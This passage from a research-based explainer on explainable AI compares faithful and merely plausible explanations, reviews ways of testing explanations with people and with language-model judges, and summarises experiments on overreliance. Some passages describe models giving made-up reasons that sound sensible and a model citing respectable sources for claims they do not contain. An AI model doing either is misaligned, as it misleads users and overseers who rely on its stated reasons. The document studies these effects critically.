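2. A model's real reasons sometimes do not fit what readers believe, especially when the model is faulty.
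3. In those cases, an inaccurate explanation will seem more reasonable than an accurate one.

Rewards for plausibility therefore make explanations most misleading when readers most need accurate ones.

A company that kept whichever explanations users preferred could hide a model's faults. For example, one classifier recognised wolves by the snow in the photos. An accurate explanation would highlight the snow, which looks silly, so users might prefer an inaccurate one that highlighted the animal's face.

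Ratings of how reasonable an explanation seems would not reveal the problem. Suppose a model has sensible reasons for 90 of 100 decisions and absurd ones for the other 10. A program that always reports the model's real reasons will seem reasonable 90 times, while one that always makes up a sensible reason will seem reasonable all 100 times and could be right about the model in 90 cases. The second program would get higher ratings, even though its mistakes would then all be about the 10 decisions that somebody ought to overturn.

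Some researchers have pursued plausibility openly. *Rationalization* (2017) set out to make software explain its actions as a person in its place would. These explanations did not have to match the program's real decision process, though they were supposed to give some insight into what it was doing. The researchers hoped that people without technical knowledge would find them easier to follow and would trust the system more. More trust is an odd goal for an explanation that may not describe the system, since readers cannot tell when the trust is deserved.

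The case for plausibility is stronger when the reader's question is not really about the model. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI system that recommends changing a patient's medication. A typical explanation would give scores such as +0.12 for age, −0.08 for blood pressure and +0.15 for kidney function, but a nurse or doctor wants to know why the change makes clinical sense for this patient. Meske and colleagues want systems to answer that question using medical knowledge and the patient's situation and, where appropriate, to put "contextual plausibility" ahead of exhaustive detail about the algorithm.

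Meske and colleagues interviewed six nursing staff in German home care, observed them at work, and interviewed six AI experts. This evidence is enough to show that a need exists, but not that plausible explanations lead to better care. They ask how to keep such explanations faithful, and who is responsible when an understandable but imperfect one informs a serious decision.

Separating the question of why a dose is sensible from the question of why the system recommended it resolves much of this dispute. The first is about medicine, and a good answer can help a nurse even if the system reached its recommendation in some other way, because she can check the argument against what she knows about the patient. But even a sound medical argument is a false answer to the second question if it played no part in the recommendation. A nurse who is given it as the system's reason may assume that the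 system took the patient's kidney function into account when it never received the test results.

Premise 3 also applies only when a model's reasons look strange, and accurate explanations often look reasonable. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a system with a selector and a predictor, like the one that classified the review about Iran. The system was designed to be faithful, but people also found the selected passages readable and could classify the documents from them about as well as the trained model. The reasons for the selector's choice can still be hidden. The study concludes that faithfulness and plausibility can go together but don't have to.

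Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation needs at least a minimum of both faithfulness and intelligibility. This suggests first rejecting explanations that fail a test of faithfulness, then letting readers choose the clearest wording among those that remain. Readers' ratings can do less harm at that stage, but they can still do some, because a refusal may have several true reasons and readers will prefer the one that sounds most respectable. If a model refused someone both for a low income and for living in the wrong postcode, and either was enough, a letter that mentioned only income would pass the faithfulness test and readers would prefer it.

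### Layers, follow-up questions and stated omissions

Providers can give a short answer first and let interested readers open a longer one. This helps when an explanation is too long, whether because it is faithful to a complicated model or because it lists everything the reader could change. It doesn't prevent false beliefs by itself. Many people will read only the short answer, so that answer must not mislead them on its own. Ana's income letter would have misled her just as badly if it had ended with a link to the full rule and she hadn't opened it.

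Follow-up questions let readers decide what is relevant. MYCIN's users could already type WHY and HOW, and Pinto and Paquette suggest that language models could now answer questions in ordinary language. A lender could offer a simpler tool, a form in which Ana changes her income, debt or tenure and sees what the model would decide. Every answer would be short and exactly right, however complicated the model was, so the form would be a good way to reduce the conflicts that involve comprehensibility. But it would not help Ana if she never thought to try a higher income with her existing debt.

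Letting a language model answer Ana's question freely brings back the problem of plausibility, because it may give a reasonable-sounding explanation without checking the lender's model. It would be safer for the language model to turn her question into a changed application, run the lender's model on it and report the result.

Stating what an explanation leaves out is the most direct way to prevent the false beliefs that come from selecting only some of the reasons, because it stops readers from assuming that the omissions are unimportant. Disclosure also helps to keep a plausible explanation from misleading readers if the provider labels a medical argument as a reason to accept the recommendation rather than an account of how the system reached it. Disclosing a simplification can also let readers recognise it as an idealisation.

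General disclaimers probably do less than specific statements. Tešić and Hahn's general warning about correlation and cause, for example, did not clearly remove people's false impression. "Other conditions may apply" could appear on every letter the lender sends, so applicants would learn to skip it. The lender knows which conditions Ana failed and can be more precise:

"We refused your application because your income of 2,800 euros is below the 3,000 we require. A higher income alone would not be enough. You would also need to owe no more than 10,000 euros or have been in your job for at least five years."

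These sentences answer both of Ana's questions, use no new terms, and would not have led her to rely on a raise. For a model this small, writing the letter carefully removes nearly all of the conflict between the criteria. With a model too complicated to write down, the lender could still find one set of changes that would work for Ana, confirm it by running the model, and tell her that a higher income alone would not be enough. But it could not give her a short and complete account of everything else that might change the decision.

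## How the criteria are measured with people

The three-sentence letter to Ana looks relevant, clear and hard to misread, but its writer already knew the lender's rule and so is a poor judge of how it reads to others. The lender has to show the letter to applicants to find out how they understand it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have developed questionnaires and interview methods for this. The questionnaires mostly record readers' impressions of an explanation, which can be very different from what they believe after reading it.

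### Checklists and satisfaction scales

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed two questionnaires in *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018). The Explanation Goodness Checklist is for researchers who did not build the system. They answer yes or no to questions such as whether the explanation helps them understand how the software works, has enough detail and lets them know how reliable the software is. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is for users who have worked with the system. They rate similar statements from 1 to 5, for example that the explanation seems complete or is useful for their goals.

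The checklist measures how comprehensible an outside expert finds an explanation. This can mislead because researchers who tick "helps me understand" are reporting their own understanding, and the lender's analyst could honestly tick it for "Failed gate one". The scale measures how comprehensible an explanation feels to users and, through the statement about goals, how relevant it feels.

To check the scale, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of XAI researchers which statements were essential for measuring satisfaction. Many found the statement that the explanation contained irrelevant details confusing, so the researchers dropped it. It was the scale's only direct check for irrelevance and the only statement for which agreement counted against the explanation. Eight volunteers then rated good and deliberately bad explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasts and phone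 navigation. The good ones averaged 42.75 points and the bad ones 30, but with so few people the difference was only marginally significant. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors, which made the test much easier than one using explanations that were fluent and true but misleading.

Holzinger and colleagues published a third questionnaire, the System Causability Scale, in 2020. According to *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), its ten items cover such things as whether explanations are timely, detailed, complete, understandable and easy to learn from. The items mix the quality of the explanation with the user's satisfaction, and mainly measure comprehensibility.

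None of these questionnaires alone can detect that an explanation has misled someone. Suppose Ana rates the letter that says only that her income is below 3,000 euros. She can honestly give it 5 for understanding, and 5 for usefulness because she now plans to negotiate a raise. She will also give it 5 for completeness because she wrongly believes it is complete. If the lender added a warning that she had failed other conditions too, she would probably lower her completeness rating, even though the warning protects her.

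Questions about trust have the same weakness. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani on a biased model. People trusted the model almost ten times more when they saw misleading explanations than when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

The results also depend on when people answer. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes research by Alam on a simulated diagnosis system. Reasons for single decisions raised people's immediate satisfaction, while explanations of the whole system affected their final judgement of how well they understood it.

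### Finding out what readers believe

Psychologists call a person's picture of how something works a mental model. *Measures for explainable AI* compares eleven ways to find out what someone's mental model is, including prediction tests like those in the section on comprehensibility.

In teach-back, readers explain the system in their own words. Ana might tell a friend what the lender requires. If she says only that you have to earn 3,000 euros, the interviewer has found her false belief without suggesting it to her. But explaining something helps people learn it, so a study that begins with teach-back may make a letter look better than it is.

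In diagramming, readers draw the parts of the system and the connections between them. Ana's drawing would show whether she thinks her debt matters, and perhaps whether she thinks five years in her job would be enough by itself. Drawing takes time, but it reveals more of what readers understand than most quick tests do.

Researchers can also plant errors in an explanation and ask readers to find them. They could give Ana a description of the lender's policy that includes the sentence "Anyone who earns 3,000 euros qualifies." If the income letter misled her, she will not mark the sentence as an error. The description also needs correct sentences that sound doubtful, or a reader who objected to everything would get full marks. *Measures for explainable AI* warns of "knowledge shields", arguments people use to protect a simple but wrong picture. For example, Ana might notice that the sentence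 conflicts with something she has read elsewhere and decide that what she read must refer to another kind of loan.

These methods can reveal both misunderstandings and false beliefs, but researchers have to tell them apart. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) points out that the usual evaluations don't directly establish whether users understood the explanation, and that non-experts may form beliefs about the whole system from an explanation of one decision. An interviewer can separate the two problems by asking Ana what the letter says and what the lender requires. If she gets the letter's content wrong, she has misunderstood it. If she reports the content correctly but adds something false about the lender, the letter has probably misled her.

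### When an artificial task gives the wrong answer

Buçinca and colleagues tested whether results from an artificial (proxy) task carry over to the real one. Both online experiments used the same 24 photographs of meals and the same simulated AI. The AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. In the proxy task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, 102 people made the judgement themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's recommendations and explanations.

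Each of these people saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Deciding for oneself: trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
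| Deciding for oneself: share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding for oneself: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

From the proxy task, a designer would have expected users to prefer the similar meals, but in the real task they preferred the ingredients. If the designer had chosen the ingredients because of that preference, users would have been worse at catching the AI's errors.

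Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People who have to predict the AI must study its explanations, but people who are making their own decision can skip them. In a further study that supports this, 11 people thought aloud while doing the real task. Their preferences resembled those in the proxy task, probably because talking about the explanations made them pay attention. Thinking aloud, a standard way to learn about mental models, can therefore change the behaviour it is meant to reveal.

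The differences in trust are small, but the main results held when the researchers repeated both experiments. The tasks differed in more than attention, because people in the proxy task already knew each meal's fat content. Whether a task is a proxy also depends on the reader. Predicting an AI's output is artificial for someone choosing a meal, but Ana needs to predict what the lender will decide if she applies again.

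### Which criteria people consider important

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers to rate how important twelve criteria are for different uses of explanations. The crowd workers had experience of investing and imagined using an AI investment adviser. One criterion was translucence, which means that an explanation makes its limits clear, such as the conditions under which it holds.

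| Use of the explanation | Highest-rated criteria |
|---|---|
| improving the model (experts only) | faithfulness, stability, communicating uncertainty |
| assessing what the system can do | comprehensibility, communicating uncertainty, translucence |
| making a decision with its help | communicating uncertainty, translucence, faithfulness |
| adapting how one uses or controls it | translucence, communicating uncertainty, faithfulness |
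| learning about the subject | stability, faithfulness, comprehensibility |
| auditing the model | faithfulness, translucence, completeness |

Faithfulness ranked first overall in both groups, averaging 4.30 out of 5 among the experts and 4.38 among the crowd workers. Translucence ranked second among the experts and third among the crowd workers. This lends some support to letters like Ana's, which state the limits of the first reason by telling her that a higher income would not be enough. Compactness and novelty ranked near the bottom. The crowd workers cared somewhat more than the experts about having explanations tailored to them.

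Like the physicians in the MYCIN team's survey, these people were only giving opinions, and people can easily rate brevity as unimportant before they have to read a long explanation. Liao and colleagues also left out contesting decisions as a use of explanations, so the rankings may not apply to an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal.

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

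*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) searched the titles and abstracts of 18,254 papers on explainable AI for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment". Only 253 papers matched, and 128 of those, or 0.7 per cent of the total, had tested an explanation method on people.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because the search terms did not include "user study", a common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7 per cent. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11 per cent of 617 machine-learning papers from 2023 and 2024. Their sample did not include papers from conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. Of the 34 people they surveyed, 11.8 per cent had run a user study in a recent project,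 and 44.1 per cent said that not knowing how to check an explanation's quality was a problem.

Many of the tests that do exist are weak. Suh and colleagues found that 13 of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and that some used only two or three experts. Some researchers simply asked participants whether they thought a method was explainable. Others compared their explanation with an obviously worse one that contained grammatical errors or faulty logic.

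### Language models as judges and stand-ins

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried using language models instead, either to rate explanations or to play the participants.

*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.4 play readers ranging from a developer to an end user and rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities. Forty-eight people also rated explanations of two models' predictions about whether one telecoms customer would leave. Across four explanations and eight qualities, the average ratings from people and from GPT-5.4 had a rank correlation of 0.69, where 1 means identical rankings.

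Some of that agreement may reflect differences between the qualities being rated rather than between the explanations. If people and the model both give high marks for clarity and low marks for revealing a system's inner workings, their ratings will correlate even if they disagree about which explanation is better. For single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for whether the explanation would help someone take the right next step. Each figure is based on only four explanations, so none is reliable.

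The model's ratings of faithfulness are even less reliable. They had almost no correlation (−0.13) with a test that, like comprehensiveness, removes the highest-ranked features. They correlated strongly with the explanations' stability, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may be partly because SHAP scored higher than LIME on both. The prompts named the explanation method, so SHAP's reputation may have influenced GPT-5.4's ratings.

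*Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 38 people with two older models, GPT-4o and a small Mistral model. Both groups identified irises from their measurements, with or without explanations, and rated the explanations on five statements based on Hoffman and colleagues' scale. The people and models did not differ significantly in how understandable they rated the explanations, though they did on several other ratings. They differed more in how they used the explanations, as people's accuracy depended significantly on whether they had one, while GPT-4o's did not.

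Explanations in specialist subjects are also hard to evaluate. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026) used language models to judge rationales for predictions about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. The models' agreement with a legal expert was fair at best, and even that result is unreliable because it comes from only 30 documents.

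Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, repeated a user study with seven language models in place of people and reproduced most of its conclusions, though some models matched people better than others. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that this was only one study and argues that reproducing an effect doesn't show a designer how people would rank several explanations. It therefore compares rankings by 14 newer models with rankings by people in five studies.

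A simulated participant may also ignore the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that language models could often predict another model's outputs from what they already knew about the task, so adding explanations changed little. *ConSim* (2025) hides the names of the possible outputs to make the simulated participant use the explanation, but does not present the results as a replacement for studies with people.

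Simulated participants are probably least useful for finding false beliefs. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) mentions a "hyper-accuracy distortion" in earlier research, where models playing ordinary people answered more accurately than people do. A model playing Ana might say that 3,000 euros is only a minimum, and the lender would conclude that the income letter didn't mislead people. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that simulated answers also change with the persona, the wording and the order of the options. A lender could therefore adjust the set-up until its letter passed.

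Simulated participants have better uses. In *UnexpectedParrots*, they try out a questionnaire before people do, to find questions that different groups interpret differently. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, recommend statistical calibration, which uses some human answers to correct the simulated ones. In a simple version, suppose a lender finds that a letter misleads 20 per cent of 1,000 simulated readers. It also tests the letter on 100 real people and finds that it misleads 50 per cent of them, but only 25 per cent of the simulated readers matched to them. The lender adds this 25-point difference to the 20 per cent to get an estimate of 45 per cent. The estimate is valid under explicit assumptions. It can also be more precise than one from the 100 people alone, but only if the simulated answers resemble the real ones closely enough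 to add information.

### A study of Ana's letter

In 2025, researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to work out reusable designs for studies of explanations. The seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus* by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, recommends checking that an explanation is accurate before testing it on people. One reason for this order, given in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), is that a study of unfaithful explanations may measure only a placebo effect. The seminar's participants also advise measuring what people think they understand separately from what they do understand, and analysing each question by itself instead of adding up the correct answers. Their example study, on improving a medical model, includes a group that gets no explanation.

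The lender could follow this advice with people who have applied for loans before. Each participant imagines being Ana, knows her income, debt and job tenure, and gets one of three letters at random:

- a bare refusal with no reason, which serves as the control
- the letter that mentions only her income
- the three-sentence letter

No participant sees more than one letter, because reading the three-sentence letter would give away the rule. Before the study, the lender checks every statement in the letters by running its model on changed versions of Ana's application, and both explanations pass.

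| Criterion | What participants do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | write down, before reading, what they would want to know | share of their questions that the letter answers, according to two independent raters |
| Comprehensibility | answer questions about what the letter says, with the letter in front of them | share of participants who answer each question correctly within a minute (not scored for the bare refusal) |
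| Resistance to misrepresentation | mark statements about the lender's policy as true, false or "I can't tell" | share who accept each false statement, minus the share in the control group |

One of the false statements would be "With an income of 3,000 euros, Ana would have got the loan." Suppose 20 per cent of the control group believe it, compared with 45 per cent of the people who read the income letter. The letter has then increased false belief by 25 percentage points. The option "I can't tell" is needed because without it guesses would be counted as beliefs. With 54 people in each group, the study would detect a difference of this size about four times in five. Detecting a rise from 20 to 30 per cent that reliably would take almost 300 people per group, so a small study could not show that the three-sentence letter is safe.

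The lender should keep the three scores separate, because in a total, a misleading letter's high score for being easy to read could offset its low score for causing false beliefs. Participants could also fill in the Satisfaction Scale right after reading. If people who accept the false statement are as satisfied as everyone else, the lender should not rely on complaints to find the problem.

Participants who imagine being Ana have no money at stake and may read more carelessly than she would, or more carefully because they know it is a test. The lender can check the result against its own records by counting the refused applicants who met the condition in their letter, applied again, and were refused because of a condition the letter left out.

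## How explanations change people's reliance on AI

Counting the refused applicants who apply again shows what people do after reading an explanation, which may differ from what they tell a researcher. But most experiments on behaviour involve readers who have more power than Ana. Suppose the lender changes its procedure so that the model only recommends and a loan officer decides. The officer can follow the recommendation or reject it, and an explanation may make either more likely.

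### Two rates instead of one accuracy figure

Appropriate reliance means following AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance means following it when it is wrong. Whether advice is right depends on the outcome, so advice to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it is wrong, even if the model applied its rule correctly. To measure reliance, researchers choose cases where they know the right answer, then record how often people follow right advice and how often they reject wrong advice.

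A single accuracy figure can hide overreliance, so researchers should report the two rates separately. In this invented table, the model gives correct advice on 80 of 100 applications.

| | Follows right advice (80 cases) | Rejects wrong advice (20 cases) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer without explanations | 64 (80%) | 16 (80%) | 80 |
| The same officer with explanations | 76 (95%) | 8 (40%) | 84 |
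| A colleague who always follows the model | 80 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 80 |

The explanations raised the officer's correct decisions from 80 to 84, but the number of wrong recommendations she accepted also rose, from 4 to 12. Counting only correct decisions misses that increase. It also fails to distinguish her earlier, careful work from that of a colleague who signs whatever the model recommends, since both get 80 right. That difference would matter if the model got worse. If its advice were right only half the time, and she accepted right recommendations and rejected wrong ones at her original rates, she would still make 80 per cent of her decisions correctly, while her colleague would drop to 50 per cent.

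For a yes-or-no decision, accuracy is a weighted average of the two rates:

accuracy = a × (share of right advice followed) + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)

Here a is the share of advice that is right. When a is 0.8, a one-point rise in the percentage of right advice that people follow makes up for a four-point fall in the percentage of wrong advice that they reject. A good accuracy figure can therefore hide more overreliance when the model is more accurate.

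An experiment also needs a comparison with advice that comes without an explanation, since advice influences people by itself. It helps to ask people for their own answers first, because someone who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer independently. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this with 27 people and a set of puzzles in which one panel of a visual pattern is missing. Participants chose an answer, saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw an explanation and could change it again. The explanations made people more confident but not more accurate. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent after the AI's answer and was 48.8 per cent after the explanation. Confidence hardly moved after the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after the explanation.

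### Explanations as a sign of competence

Explanations can make people more willing to follow an AI's advice without helping them judge it better. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues showed that explanations made people agree with an AI's recommendations more often, whether or not the recommendations were right (cited in Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*). One likely reason is that people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. A loan officer, for example, may assume that a system able to justify its recommendation must know what it is doing, and so never examine the justification.

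If people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, even an empty explanation should have some effect. Eiband and colleagues tested this in 2019 with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain no useful information. A lender's version might read, "The model recommends a refusal because its analysis of the application led to this result." Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) cite the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* as evidence that such explanations can increase trust. But people who report more trust may still reject the advice, so the finding supports the idea of a competence cue without establishing that empty explanations change decisions.

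On average, explanations have improved people's performance only slightly more than AI advice alone. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on tasks in which people choose between fixed options. People with both AI advice and explanations did better than people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people with AI advice alone by only 0.09. This second difference was 0.05 in the studies least at risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in the studies most at risk. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ reliably in their effects. Haag analysed performance and did not measure good and bad reliance separately, so the small average gain could mean that explanations do almost nothing or that they strongly increase both kinds of reliance.

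Mishra and colleagues measured both rates. They asked 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars to judge whether the asking prices in 16 advertisements were reasonable or too high. The language model GPT-5.1 gave advice based on each car's photographs and specifications, and was right about 12 of the 16 cars. One group of 60 saw only this advice. Other groups also saw a written explanation, the model's separate verdicts from the photographs alone and the specifications alone, or both the explanation and the verdicts.

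| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| overall advice | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| advice and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| advice and explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| advice, separate verdicts and explanations | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Accuracy and overreliance both rise from the top row to the bottom. Compared with people who saw only the advice, people who saw everything followed correct advice about 10 percentage points more often and rejected wrong advice about 8 points less often. They behaved almost as if they had decided to agree with the AI more, which raised their accuracy because the AI was right more often than they were. Someone who always followed the AI would have scored 75 per cent, higher than any group did.

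The effect of the explanations alone looks more favourable. Averaged over the groups with and without separate verdicts, explanations significantly raised how often people followed right advice, from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while how often they rejected wrong advice stayed about the same (40.0 per cent without explanations and 37.7 with them). But Mishra and colleagues found no significant difference between the effects of explanations on people's willingness to follow right and wrong advice, so these figures do not establish that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Each participant received only four pieces of wrong advice, so the experiment measured overreliance on wrong advice less precisely than reliance on right advice.

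The separate verdicts are a clearer example of a competence cue. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, people who saw them followed right advice more often (80.0 per cent of the time, up from 70.8) and rejected wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, down from 37.5). Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right three quarters of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. Participants treated the agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. Showing conflicting verdicts, which might have served as a warning, had almost no effect.

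### How well people catch wrong answers

Palod and colleagues studied what explanations do when readers, unlike used-car buyers judging a price, can't work out the answer themselves. They showed people who had finished high school difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged whether eight answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct judgement.

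There were five groups of 25. The chain of thought was R1's own, while other models wrote the summaries and the arguments.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| a summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| an argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
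| arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Their figures only partly support this. Compared with people who saw the answer alone, those who saw one-sided arguments accepted both right and wrong answers more often, but those who saw the chain of thought accepted wrong answers no more often. People who saw arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. However, each percentage rests on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of 7 points could easily be due to chance. Acceptance of right answers rose by nearly 15 points with the chain of thought, which is more convincing.

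Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 87 per cent of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36 per cent when they did not. About 55 per cent of the answers whose chain of thought they found helpful were right, compared with about 44 per cent of the others (calculated from the published figures). Participants therefore relied on their impression of the reasoning more heavily than its weak link to correctness justified.

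In another of Cohen and colleagues' experiments, explanations improved both rates. Eighty people answered ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, with advice that was right on six of them. ChatGPT-5 supplied the advice and one set of explanations, and human experts had written another set. Rejecting wrong advice counted only if the participant then chose the right answer.

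| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Corrected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| advice alone | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| advice and the model's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| advice and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| advice and the language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who saw the language model's explanations answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 48.5 per cent for people who saw only the AI's advice and 60 per cent for the AI alone. They still failed to correct more than half of the wrong advice. But such large gains in both accepting correct advice and correcting wrong advice can't come from people simply agreeing with the AI more often. The study was small, with 20 people in each group, and the paper prints the same test result for corrections as for overall accuracy, so one of them may be an error.

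The same researchers found no such gain in a separate experiment with 100 people on visual puzzles. Those who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2 per cent of the wrong advice, compared with 37.5 per cent for those who saw the probabilities, though the differences between the kinds of help fell just short of statistical significance. The two experiments used different AI models as well as different tasks, so it is hard to tell which caused the different results.

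Some mistakes in an explanation are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one moral judgement about an everyday scenario with a picture, and a chain of thought leading to that judgement. They had planted a single type of error in some of the chains. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and how much they agreed with the judgement.

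| Planted error | Reported an error | Agreement (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 15.5% | 4.21 |
| a missing step or premise | 39.4% | 4.00 |
| a contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 |
| an invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 |

Most people noticed contradictions and inventions, and agreed less with the judgements that relied on them. Most did not notice when something was missing, and their agreement hardly changed. Although 39.4 per cent reported an error in those cases, some of these reports were probably false alarms, since 15.5 per cent reported an error where the researchers had planted none. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps, the kind of fault in Ana's income letter, were the most common error in the ordinary output of six models that interpret images.

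Tone also affected scrutiny. Phrases such as "clearly" and "without doubt" reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39 per cent, with no detectable change in agreement or trust. The study gave participants no advice to follow, so it measured how carefully they read rather than how much they relied on the AI. It also asked them directly about errors, and people who aren't asked may notice fewer.

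### Sources and evidence

An explanation can also point to outside sources. In an experiment presented in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, Kim and colleagues had people answer factual questions with the help of a language model. As Palod and colleagues report, explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the model cited sources or its explanation contained inconsistencies. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) suggest that sources make an answer easier to check, whereas an explanation may only make it feel complete. They add that people who saw explanations asked the model fewer follow-up questions.

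In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out a problem with this interpretation. People clicked on at least one source only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, and the researchers had selected the sources for their quality. Participants may therefore have reacted to a website's reputation rather than its contents, in which case the sources worked as another cue. A model could exploit this by citing respectable websites for claims they do not contain.

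To make checking easier, Warren and colleagues put the evidence on the same screen as the AI's verdict. They showed 208 people eight claims, including one that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI judged each claim true or false and gave its level of certainty, and participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. One group read an explanation of the verdict that drew on two documents. A second group read an explanation of the AI's certainty, which described where the documents agreed or conflicted with each other or with the claim. A control group saw only the verdict and certainty.

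| Explanation | Used right verdicts | Used wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| of the AI's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |
| none | 72.8% | 35.5% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. All participants could open the documents, and 64 per cent opened both for every claim. In the control group, 83 per cent opened all the evidence, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of people who had read an explanation. Many readers evidently used the explanation in place of some of the evidence, but they were not reliably worse at rejecting wrong verdicts.

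Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that explanations need not cause overreliance when evidence is readily available. But every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't confirm that it was responsible. Participants could also choose "do more research" without having to do any. A busy fact-checker would probably choose it less often.

### Persuasion or a cheaper way to check

One reading of this evidence is that explanations mainly persuade people. This best fits the used-car experiment, in which people followed the AI more without getting better at recognising its mistakes. It also fits the visual puzzles, where people became more confident but no more accurate, and the finding that confident wording makes readers less critical. On this view, explanations normally lead to overreliance, and a provider should add them only if it wants people to follow the model more.

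The other reading is that explanations help people who can use them to check the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against the effort of doing the task, so explanations reduce overreliance when checking takes less effort. They studied this with mazes and simulated AI advice. Tracing a drawn route through a maze takes much less work than finding one, and a route that runs through a wall is visibly wrong. If the explanation were a page of text describing each turn, a reader might find it quicker to solve the maze or just trust the AI.

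Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation is useful if it lets the reader confirm or reject the AI's answer, and that explanations rarely do. An explanation can be easy to read and still not allow this. "The model is 90 per cent sure" takes a second to read, but it gives a loan officer no way to check the case in front of her. If the explanation is "The applicant earns 2,800 euros, and we require 3,000", she can check that figure against the payslip. If the payslip shows 3,800, she has caught an error that she would otherwise have found only by going through the whole application.

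The LSAT experiment is the best evidence for this second interpretation. Readers can check each step of a verbal argument against the question, whereas a description of shapes in a puzzle may be nearly as hard to check as the puzzle is to solve. The errors in Park and colleagues' study follow a similar pattern. Readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, and an invented detail by looking at the picture. To find a missing step, they have to work out what should have been there, which is close to doing the reasoning themselves. Ease of checking does not explain everything. The experts' LSAT explanations should also have been easy to check against the questions, yet people corrected fewer errors with them than with the language model's.

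Mishra and colleagues say their explanations did not help because the explanations described how the model had produced its output but provided no new evidence about the car. The same distinction may explain why people who saw the model's workings in the experiment with New York flats were worse at correcting its mistake.

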